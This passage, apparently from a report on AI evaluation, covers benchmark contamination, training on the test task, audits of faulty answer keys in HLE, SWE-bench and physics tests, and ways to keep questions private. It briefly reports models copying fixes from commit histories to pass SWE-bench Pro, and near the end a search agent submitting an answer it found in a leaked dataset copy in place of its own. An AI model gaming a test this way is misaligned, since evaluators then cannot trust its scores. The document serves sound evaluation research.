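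They checked the method on 61 models that they had fine-tuned on test questions or paraphrases. Using new questions of the same kind, it detected 98% of these models, compared with 71% for the best older method. The estimates of δ closely followed the true inflation, which they knew because they had trained on only half of each test. Among public models, they estimated inflation of 8.3 points for Mistral-7B on GSM8K and 6.6 points for Llama 3 70B on ARC-Challenge.

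ConStat measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If all of them had the same exposure as the suspect model, δ would be close to zero. For a new frontier model, reference models that are both strong enough and less exposed may also be hard to find, and the curve is least reliable beyond the strongest reference model. Dekoninck and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to write their new questions, which may make those questions easier for that model.

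Some exams are harder than others, so comparing a model's scores on this year's and last year's competition problems needs the same correction. It also needs more problems than one competition provides. With 30 problems in each AIME set and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two years is about ±20 points. Running the model many times on each problem reduces the error from variation between runs, but not the error from having so few problems. Tests that keep adding new problems can build up larger samples.

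### Training on the test task

A model's score can also rise because its developer gave it practice on similar tasks. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) say this includes adding question-and-answer examples to pre-training and choosing a data mix because it improved benchmark scores. They consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable. Scores can rise this way without any test item leaking, and a matched test like GSM1k can't detect the effect, because practice on school mathematics should help equally with old and new problems.

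Researchers compared 56 open base models (models that haven't been post-trained) with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. With the same pre-training compute, models from after November 2023 outscored older ones by an average of 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. After this fine-tuning, the newer models' lead almost disappeared and was no longer statistically significant.

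Changing the question format provided evidence that leaked answers weren't the main cause of the newer models' lead. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, evaluators usually don't show the model the options together, and they take the answer it assigns the highest probability as its choice. Newer models had no clear lead in this format, but they had a large one when the researchers listed the options as A to D, as in MMLU. When the researchers switched MMLU to the first format, the newer models' lead vanished. The newer models appear to have been better at answering multiple-choice questions rather than more knowledgeable.

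If training on multiple-choice questions raises a model's MMLU score, the improvement is real for someone who wants the model to answer such questions. But when MMLU is used to measure knowledge, the gain is inflation and a problem of construct validity, because it makes a model with more of this training look more knowledgeable than an equally knowledgeable one with less.

### Fine-tuning every model before the test

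Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose that evaluators always give every model the same further training, as practice, before comparing them. Doing so moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one model by 21. To check that the correction works, they fine-tuned only some of the older models, which gave those models a lead similar to that of the newer ones. The lead disappeared once every model had the same further training.

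Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried this on 61 open-weight models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well two benchmarks' rankings agreed. It is the share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of pairs, up from 76%. Rankings after equal fine-tuning are therefore a better guide to how models will compare on another task, if the user also plans to fine-tune.

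The correction depends on the practice data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that one small model's accuracy on a mathematics test varied by over 16 points between fine-tuning datasets. They suggest reinforcement learning, which strengthens the kinds of answer that earn a reward. The model practises first on one question with a known answer, then on the test questions without their answers, where it earns a reward for giving the answer that it produces most often. Models did about as well on a half of the test that the researchers had left out of the practice, which suggests that training on the test questions did not inflate the scores.

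Before this treatment, specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model outscored the base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards the lead almost disappeared, although a version trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel infer that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But their treatment is itself a form of post-training, so the specialised versions may still have gained useful skills, even though the base model could reach similar scores with little extra training.

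Giving every model equal practice before a test could also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a 2026 conference paper, models leaderboards as a game between developers. Under current rules, the game has no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. If evaluators tune every model before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, in which the leaderboard ranks models by their underlying quality.

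None of the three fine-tuning studies applied the correction to a closed model. To do so, an evaluator needs either the model's parameters or a fine-tuning service from the company, which would control how the training works and which models are available. Enough practice data may also be expensive or impossible to find, especially if a developer trained on private material for the same task. Even when the correction is possible, the corrected score measures what a model could do after further training, whereas most customers of a closed model use it as sold.

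## Building a curated test set and checking its answer key

Evaluators can choose the test even when they have no control over a closed model's training data. In a curated test set, people select or write each item, check its reference answer and decide how to grade responses. Mistakes at any of these steps can distort scores as much as contamination does. In 2026, audits of well-known physics and programming tests traced most of the failures they examined to wrong reference answers, missing information or faulty grading.

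### Defining the ability and finding items

Test builders start by defining the ability they want to measure precisely enough to decide which items belong. "Physics" is too vague, since it could mean exam exercises, laboratory work or inventing a theory. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) narrows it to research calculations with a single checkable answer. That definition leaves out deciding what to calculate, which is a large part of a physicist's job.

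The next decision is where to get the items. Existing exam questions are cheap, but models have probably trained on them. Records of real work, such as bug reports, are realistic, but people wrote them for colleagues who already knew the background. Newly commissioned items cost the most but are the least likely to be in training data.

Chandra and colleagues found a fairly quick way for busy specialists to write test problems. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their own recent papers and changed a parameter, such as the number of space-time dimensions. They could then get the new answer by adapting their own code, while anyone else would have to find the paper, reconstruct the method and work out what to change. One of these problems took its author about a day. Because the methods had been published, even though the answers hadn't, the test partly measures how well a model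 can find or recall the right paper.

### Blind answering in GPQA

An author who overlooks something when writing a question will probably overlook it again when checking the answer. Test builders therefore ask other experts to answer the question without seeing the reference answer.

Rein and colleagues had specialists write and check the questions for GPQA, the graduate-level science test that Soofi S's developers accidentally trained on. They hired 61 people who had or were working towards doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry. One specialist wrote each multiple-choice question, a second answered it blind and suggested changes, and a third answered the revised version. Three skilled people from other fields then tried each question with unrestricted web access, spending over half an hour on it on average.

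The specialists chose the reference answer 65% of the time on the full set of 546 questions, compared with 34% for people from other fields. The specialists' figure rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes they later recognised. Some of the remaining disagreements may be over sound questions that were too hard for the specialists, but others are probably over questions with a wrong or debatable reference answer. The 198 questions in GPQA Diamond are mainly those that both specialists got right and most people from other fields got wrong.

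Agreement between three specialists makes a wrong answer much less likely, although all three could have learned the same mistake. Rein and colleagues chose the GPQA Diamond questions partly because the checkers had answered them correctly, so the checkers' own scores on that set are a poor human baseline.

### Selecting hard questions for Humanity's Last Exam

Builders also filter items by difficulty, because a test that every model passes can't be used to compare them. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) took this filtering further than GPQA did. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe the process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions in return for co-authorship and a chance at prizes of $500 or $5,000.

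Contributors first had to try each question on several leading models, including GPT-4o and o1. A question with an exact short answer went on to review only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed. Reviewers with graduate degrees narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, from which the organisers and expert reviewers chose 2,500 for the public test and others for a private set.

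The reviewers' check was much weaker than blind answering. They checked that questions followed the guidelines, but the organisers didn't expect them to verify every solution in full. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

### Why a difficulty filter collects faulty items

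A model can fail a question because the question is hard or because the reference answer is wrong, so keeping only the questions it fails does not separate hard questions from those with wrong answers.

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 100 have a wrong reference answer. The filter removes the 70% of the 900 sound questions that the models answer correctly, leaving 270. It also removes the 5% of faulty questions on which the models give the same wrong answer as the contributor, leaving 95. The share of faulty questions rises from 10% to 95/365, or 26%.

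Filtering with better models raises the share of faulty questions further. If the models answer 95% of the sound questions correctly, only 45 sound questions pass the filter along with the same 95 faulty ones, so 68% of the final test is faulty. A builder who filters with a strong model therefore needs to check the surviving questions more carefully than the original submissions.

The filter also makes some comparisons unfair. On HLE, o1 scored 8.0%, and DeepSeek R1 scored 8.5% on the text-only questions. This is weak evidence that R1 was as good as o1, because contributors had discarded most of the questions that o1 could answer but had not tested the questions on R1. Chandra and colleagues avoided both problems by asking contributors for the hardest problems they could think of without rejecting those that AI could solve.

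### What audits of HLE found

Before release, HLE's organisers recruited students from leading US universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. The organisers revised the test after each round and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the final reference answers. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions estimated the rate at about 18%, or 25% if a single expert's objection was enough to flag a question. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientists, reported that about 29% of the biology and chemistry answers were wrong or misleading.

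These figures don't all measure the same thing, since an expert can object to a correct answer. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors describe cases in which only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question. Even the lowest figure is a serious problem once models score above 80%, because most of their apparent failures could then be on disputed questions.

The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covered the whole public set. Outside experts checked each question and answer, the team compared the reference answers with repeated attempts by several models, and its own experts at Alibaba made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect scores.

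One faulty question was about speculative decoding, in which a fast draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. The question was how often the proposals would be accepted if the two models were identical. The reference answer was less than 100%, because hardware can introduce tiny numerical differences. In theory the answer is 100%, so the experts corrected the reference answer.

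GPT-5.2's score rose from 33.4% to 43.3% on the corrected test. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. If the score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the changed ones make up about 26% of the text-only test (the overall gain of 9.95 points divided by the gain of 38.04 points on the changed questions). The same calculation gives the same share for most of the other models.

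These corrections may slightly favour current models, because the auditors used models' answers to find suspect questions and propose repairs. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk but doesn't remove it. HLE's developers have since released a refined subset of 1,000 questions, called HLE-Diamond.

### Grading rules and the physics audit

Even when the reference answer is correct, a grader can mark an equivalent answer wrong. In PHYBench, a physics test, one problem asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. A model answered P/(3√6), and the reference answer was √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

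Builders can use a language model to grade answers, which handles such cases better but makes its own mistakes. Chandra and colleagues instead gave a value for every quantity in a problem, so that the answer was a number or list of numbers that a program could check. This works only if the question specifies every convention that affects the number. After their final runs, they found two questions that left a convention unspecified, and changed the grading to accept answers based on any convention the models had used.

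*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such faults occur. Physicists reviewed problems in their own subfields from six tests and attributed each apparent model error to the item, the grader or the model.

| Test | Faulty item | Faulty grading | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE, physics questions | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
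| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| CritPt | 21 | Unknown | 5 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | Unknown | 2 |
| Total | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Only 19 of the 308 cases (6%) were due to model errors. The corrected scores are harder to interpret. On the HLE physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed 86 faulty questions from the original 202, leaving 116. They had reviewed only questions that the model got wrong on every attempt in an earlier run. If the model had scored zero on the 86 removed questions, removing them would alone have raised its score to 82%. The review would also have missed questions where the model's answer matched a wrong reference answer.

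The results for CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, are more convincing. The physicists reviewed all 50 questions, not just those the model had failed. They repaired 29 and dropped only one, and GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Keeping reference answers secret makes scores hard to check. On CritPt, a test of research-level physics, GPT-5.6-Sol's published score was 32.3% on 70 problems. Physicists who couldn't see the official answers worked out their own for 56 of the problems, and the model scored 82.6% on these with the original wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, about twice the published figure. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation, but outsiders can't tell whether the problem lies in the official answers or the official grader.

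### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a flawed test is SWE-bench, a programming test released in 2023 and built from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or requested feature, along with the code as it was before programmers dealt with it. The model then changes the code, which must pass two sets of automated tests that the model can't see. One set checks that the change works, and the other checks that it hasn't broken anything else.

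Many of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This subset became a standard measure of coding ability. By early 2026 the best score had reached 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published on 23 February, describes a second and deeper check. OpenAI chose 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any problem they found. They judged 59.4% of the tasks, or 82, to be seriously flawed:

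- In 49 tasks, the hidden tests were too strict and rejected correct solutions. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26 tasks, the hidden tests checked for features that the description didn't ask for. In one case, the programmers had fixed three problems at once, and the description covered only one.
- The other 7 tasks had various other flaws.

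If a model failed all 82 flawed tasks and solved the other 418, it would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was close to that ceiling, which could explain why progress had slowed. The ceiling is only approximate, because the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't audit may also have flaws, and a model can sometimes pass a flawed task.

Flawed tasks can help detect contamination. A correct solution to a fair task could come from skill or memory, but skill is a poor explanation when the task leaves out essential information. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included that parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

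Flawed tasks also make the score hard to interpret. A model that scored 80.9% would have solved about 97% of the other 418 tasks if it passed none of the flawed ones, but only about 89% if it passed 31 of them.

### The recall probe

OpenAI then tested for memorisation directly with an automated version of elicited recall. It gave GPT-5 the description, tests and reference solution for each task and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns per task and could change its approach after each reply. A model acting as judge rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't supplied that information itself, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published.

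All three models recalled details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced the key lines of one solution when given a fragment of the task description. Gemini 3 Flash returned details of a task's description and solution, including line numbers, when given only the task's ID number.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. The comment was in the project's code until the fix deleted it, so the quotation is evidence that the model trained on the project, but not necessarily on the benchmark. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model recalled, so the probe shows that contamination exists but not how much it raised scores.

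### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test from Scale AI with longer tasks. OpenAI's probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but no model had reproduced a complete solution. The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the announcement to 8 July 2026, less than five months after OpenAI endorsed the test.

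An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspect, and OpenAI reviewed them in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected the code and ran the tests several times, and a researcher made the final decision. The researcher judged 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the test set, to be broken. In the other, five engineers examined each task and judged 249, or 34.1%, to be broken. The engineers formed their own view first but could then read the automated analysis, so the two counts aren't fully independent. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

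The table compares the best scores with the ceiling for a model that fails every broken task.

| | Verified | Pro, agents' count | Pro, engineers' count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the test | 500 | 731 | 731 |
| Tasks judged flawed or broken | 82 | 200 | 249 |
| Ceiling if a model fails them all | 83.6% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Best score at the time | 80.9% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Fewest broken tasks the best model can have passed | 0 | 56 | 105 |

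The best model scored 80.3% on Pro, which means it solved 587 of the 731 tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks were sound and 249 were broken, so the model must have passed at least 105 of the broken ones.

### How a model can pass a broken task

Some tasks are broken because their hidden tests check only part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers named this fault more often than any other in 9.4% of Pro's tasks, or about 69. Even if the best model passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 36 tasks that were broken mainly for other reasons.

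A model can also guess what an overly strict test requires. For example, a model that has learned programmers' naming conventions might choose `get_annotation` without being told to. A model that saw the original solution during training could recall the name instead.

Copying solutions can also raise a model's score, even if no task was in its training data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories (records of changes to the code).

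Strict tests therefore lower models' scores, while incomplete tests raise them. Readers can't correct a published score by subtracting the broken tasks unless they know which of those tasks the model passed. An audit of only the tasks that models fail will also miss the faults that raise scores. OpenAI's audit of Verified covered tasks that o3 often failed, and its main findings included no incomplete tests. The audit of Pro screened the whole public set and found dozens of them.

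### When the model is right and the answer key is wrong

TheoPhysEval, published in October 2026, has 50 unpublished problems from specialists in fields ranging from fluid dynamics to quantum gravity. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them with web access, for an average of under $3 each. Chandra and colleagues at first thought the model had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions, and each corrected answer matched the model's.

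Once models are this strong, builders should treat a disagreement between a model and the reference answer as a reason to check both. This is easiest in a pilot, a trial run on a few models before anyone reports scores. A model's stated confidence can also help identify faulty questions. In Zhai and colleagues' audit, the gap between GPT-5.2's stated confidence and its accuracy on the revised questions fell from 63 to 28 points after they corrected them, which means many of its confident "errors" had been right.

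A pilot like this misses the same kind of error as an audit of failures. If a model and a contributor make the same mistake, their answers agree and nobody looks further. Some of TheoPhysEval's contributors used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared mistakes more likely. Builders can reduce this risk by having experts recheck a random sample of the items that models passed.

Fifty problems are also too few to separate the best models. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with web access, and GPT-6 Astra solved the same 46 plus three more. If each model were equally likely to be the one that solved each of those three, the same model would solve all three a quarter of the time. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so another run might give a different gap.

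### Construct validity

A test can have a perfect answer key and still not measure the ability it is named for. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many left the ability undefined or used a disputed definition, and only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models.

The mix of items also determines what a score means. Mathematics makes up 41% of HLE, far more than any other subject, and chemistry makes up 7%. A 10-point improvement in mathematics alone raises the total score by about 4 points, while the same improvement in chemistry raises it by 0.7.

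Physics gives the clearest example of what closed questions don't test. Ansari and colleagues found that the best models solved most well-posed problems, but the AI agents they tried on several open problems in theoretical physics didn't fully solve any of them. Chandra and colleagues similarly found that current agents are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to a more tractable one when they get stuck. They describe this as an impression they couldn't quantify, and the weakness may not last. For now, a score of 98% on physics calculations is good evidence that a model can do a calculation a physicist has specified, but not that it can run a research project.

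SWE-bench takes its task descriptions from conversations in which programmers could ask each other what they meant, but the model is given only part of the discussion and can't ask for clarification. OpenAI now favours tests that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation, and its GDPval benchmark uses privately written tasks and trained human graders.

### Choosing items for one's own use

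An organisation choosing a model for a particular job has an advantage over builders of general benchmarks because it can sample the work itself. A law firm could draw 200 requests at random from last year's files, remove confidential details and have a lawyer write down what a good response must contain. It should keep the easy requests, because they are part of the job and a model that fails them would cause serious problems. With 200 independent right-or-wrong items and 80% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about ±5.5 points, which is enough to reject a poor model but not to rank two good ones.

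A second lawyer should then answer some of the items blind. If the two lawyers often disagree, the items need clearer wording or a grading rule that accepts more than one answer. Checking a random sample also gives an upper limit on the error rate. If 100 randomly chosen items have no faults, the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all its items are faulty. At a fault rate of 3%, a sample of 100 would have no faults only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

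The acceptable error rate in the answer key depends on how well the models score. If 5% of the reference answers are wrong and a model scores 60%, at most an eighth of its apparent failures come from the key. If the model scores 90%, the key could account for half of its apparent failures. Whenever the firm corrects an item, it should regrade every model on the new version, because scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

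## Keeping test questions out of training and out of reach

Test builders have to decide who may see their questions. Publishing the questions lets outsiders look for mistakes, but crawlers can then collect the questions for training. If the builders keep the questions private, outsiders have to trust them, and the questions still reach a developer's servers whenever someone tests a closed model.

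### Canary strings and encrypted files

The easiest protection is to put a canary string, usually a long random one, in a test's files so that developers can find and exclude them from training data. Ordinary pages don't contain the string, so the filter removes almost nothing else. It works only if developers run it, which outsiders usually can't check. It also misses questions copied to a forum or another dataset without the string.

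Outsiders can also use a canary string to look for signs that a model trained on a test. Nobody can guess a long random string, so a model that completes one from its first few characters must have trained on a document that contained it. That document may not have been the test, since people sometimes quote canary strings when writing about them.

Some authors publish their questions in an encrypted file and give evaluators the password. A crawler that downloads the file gets only unreadable text, so this protection doesn't need a filter, but it depends on everyone who opens the file keeping the contents off the web. Datasets that people can download only after agreeing to conditions have the same weakness. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) points out that anyone with access can upload an open copy, deliberately or by mistake, and reports finding such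 copies of Humanity's Last Exam, with the answers, on Hugging Face.

Evaluators can also leak questions by publishing transcripts of a model's attempts. Epoch AI makes visitors solve a CAPTCHA before they can read its transcripts, and for its mathematics test FrontierMath, it publishes transcripts only for the public questions.

### Private tests and the developer's servers

Crawlers can't collect a test that never goes on the web. Testing a closed model still exposes the questions to its developer. The developer doesn't receive the reference answers but could pay experts to work them out, though it is more likely to train on stored prompts by accident.

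Evaluators can reduce this risk by using a business account whose terms exclude customers' inputs from training, or by negotiating a contract that requires the company to delete the inputs soon after the test. The evaluator would have a legal claim if the company broke these terms, but a breach would be hard to discover because the training data is secret.

Evaluators can test an open-weight model without sending the questions to its developer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on the servers of Fireworks, a hosting company, "for data security". The model did as well on public benchmarks there as on DeepSeek's own service. But requests to Fireworks failed so often that Epoch used only a random 100 of its 290 private problems, which made the margin of error about 1.7 times as wide.

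*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious remedy, a system called TRUCE. Either the test's owner hosts the model, or a secure computing environment brings the model and the questions together. However, companies rarely hand over the parameters of a proprietary model, and the paper warns that such arrangements raise costs for open-source developers and limit how often anyone can run the test.

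### ARC-AGI's public, semi-private and private tasks

ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a few pairs of grids that follow a hidden rule, and the model has to produce the right output for a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, divides the puzzles by who can see them:

- Public tasks are on the web, and anyone may train on them.
- Semi-private tasks are for testing commercial models. The Foundation doesn't publish them, but it does send them to the companies' servers.
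- Private tasks are for a competition in which entries run offline, so the tasks stay under the organisers' control.

This division limited the damage when Anthropic misreported its training data. The company first wrote that it had trained Claude Opus 4.5 only on the public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. In its corrected *System Card* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it had combined the public training and test tasks, reshuffled them and trained on a new split. The company also replaced a chart of scores on the public test tasks with the Foundation's semi-private scores. Without the semi-private set, nobody could have told what the model had learned from what it had memorised.

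Holding back test questions still doesn't correct for a model's practice on similar ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 94% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on its public tasks, and 69% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 without specific training. The model probably didn't reach 94% by memorising answers, but familiarity with that kind of puzzle may have helped.

### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

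Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a test of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. OpenAI had paid for it, but Epoch couldn't disclose this without OpenAI's permission. Epoch received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December, with a record score on the test. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known who was paying.

Under the terms described in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. OpenAI therefore had a test that its competitors couldn't study. The table shows what OpenAI could see before Epoch revised the test in 2026. The figures for Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems,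 come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Problems | Number | What OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 250 | Statements and solutions |
| Original set, holdout | 50 | Statements only |
| Tier 4, private problems | 28 | Statements and solutions |
| Tier 4, holdout | 20 | Neither |

In a reply to the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch disclosed that it had a "verbal agreement" that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. A developer that honored such an agreement could still test several versions of a model on the problems and keep the best one. OpenAI went further and said it hadn't used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's reported score but said Epoch couldn't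 vouch for it before testing the model on the holdout.

A holdout of 50 problems can reveal only a large advantage. If a model scores about 80% on both parts of the original set, the 95% margin on the difference is about ±12 points. OpenAI also has the statements of those 50 problems, so it could have obtained solutions to them. The Tier 4 holdout doesn't have that weakness, although it is even smaller.

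The early Tier 4 results showed no sign of an unfair advantage. Over two runs in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 private problems, including five in the holdout. It solved 25% of the problems OpenAI hadn't seen and 11% of those it had. If access made no difference and the two groups were equally hard, the holdout would contain at least five of the eight about 18% of the time. Eight solved problems are too few to rule out a modest advantage, but a large one would probably have led to a higher solve rate on the problems OpenAI had seen.

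Scores have since risen steeply. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the best FrontierMath result at 94% by September 2026.

### Refreshed tests and training cut-offs

Builders can also avoid contamination by using questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so evaluators can score a model only on problems published after its training cut-off, the date of the latest material in its training data. LiveBench covers more subjects, including mathematics, reasoning and language, and regularly adds questions based on recent sources such as competitions and news articles. These questions can be public during the test because the model finished training before anyone wrote them.

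This works only if the developer gives an accurate cut-off date that covers all the training data. Some developers give no date, and others give one that covers only part of the data. Anthropic says the public web data for Claude Opus 4.6 runs to May 2025, but the model also trained on data from contractors, users and other companies, for which it gives no date. The model came out in February 2026, so problems published in those nine months could have entered its training through those sources.

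Problems from before the cut-off are even riskier. AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, was held in February 2025, three months before Opus 4.6's cut-off. The model scored 99.8% on it, and Anthropic warned that contamination may have inflated the score.

A recent cut-off also leaves few problems to use. If contest sites provide 50 suitable problems a month, a model with a cut-off three months ago can be tested on 150, which gives a 95% margin of error of ±6.4 percentage points at 80% accuracy. To compare two models, evaluators need problems newer than both cut-offs, so the later cut-off determines how many they can use.

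Some test builders update their questions automatically. Al-Lawati and colleagues give the example of AntiLeakBench, which generates questions about facts that changed after a model's cut-off. They object that public questions soon enter the next round of training data, and that a changing test makes it hard to follow progress over several years. Evaluators can partly solve the second problem by rerunning old models on the new questions, as long as companies still offer those models.

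### Generated questions and unsolved problems

A program can generate new questions on demand and compute their answers, as GSM-Symbolic does with templates. A template with three blanks, each filled with a whole number from 1 to 99, has 99³ (about 970,000) versions, so a model is unlikely to have memorised the one it gets.

A model can still learn the template used to generate the questions. If the generator is public, a developer can use it to produce unlimited practice questions, and a high score then shows only that the model can answer that type of question. The method also suits only subjects where a program can work out the answer, such as arithmetic, logic puzzles and simple coding. It doesn't suit legal disputes, because a program can't produce reliable reference answers for them.

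Unsolved problems offer better protection, because there is no known answer to leak. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so the test doesn't need a reference answer. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

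Even here, exposure is hard to rule out. A solution might already be in an obscure paper, or a model might combine published results in a way that mathematicians would count as legitimate research. The test also can't rank four models that all score zero, and each problem becomes unsuitable once someone publishes a solution.

### Questions that models can answer but not train on

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed publishing test questions in a form that a model can use to produce an answer but not to learn from. The idea relies on how a Transformer, the design behind most language models, processes text. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, which later tokens use to draw information from that token. The model stores these lists in a KV cache while it writes so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

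For a question of t tokens and a model with L layers, the authors of a test would publish

(K and V for tokens 1 to t in all L layers, h, Y).

Here h is the internal state of the question's last token in the layer before the final one, and Y is the answer in plain text. From K, V and h, the model can compute the first token of its reply and then continue as usual. Pre-training, by contrast, minimises

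−Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the negative log-probability of each token given the ones before it. Computing this requires the question's actual tokens, which the authors of the test wouldn't publish.

A cache from one model doesn't fit another, so test authors would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model. Evaluators would then translate the cache for each new model with a mapping calculated from the two models' parameters. Al-Lawati and colleagues base this proposal on experiments in which researchers joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. Those experiments don't show that translated test questions would give accurate scores. Al-Lawati and colleagues call for comparing scores on plain and encoded versions of existing tests.

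The proposal has several other limits:

- Attackers can reconstruct text from a KV cache, although this is much harder with newer designs than with older ones.
- For Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes. Al-Lawati and his co-authors estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes.
- The method doesn't suit long conversations or tests of agents, where each step depends on what the model did before.
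- Only someone with a model's parameters can translate the cache and load it, so the developer would have to run the test on a closed model.

The protection against deliberate training also looks weaker than the paper suggests. A developer could use the published cache to compute the probability a model assigns to each token in the published answer, then adjust the model's parameters to raise those probabilities. The format would mainly prevent accidental training, since files of numbers would be useless to a crawler collecting text.

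### Answers that models find during the test

A model that never trained on a question can still find the answer online while taking the test. Han and colleagues call this search-time contamination. They tested three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA. They counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of it from Hugging Face. This happened for about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one case, an agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in a copy of the dataset and submitted that one instead.

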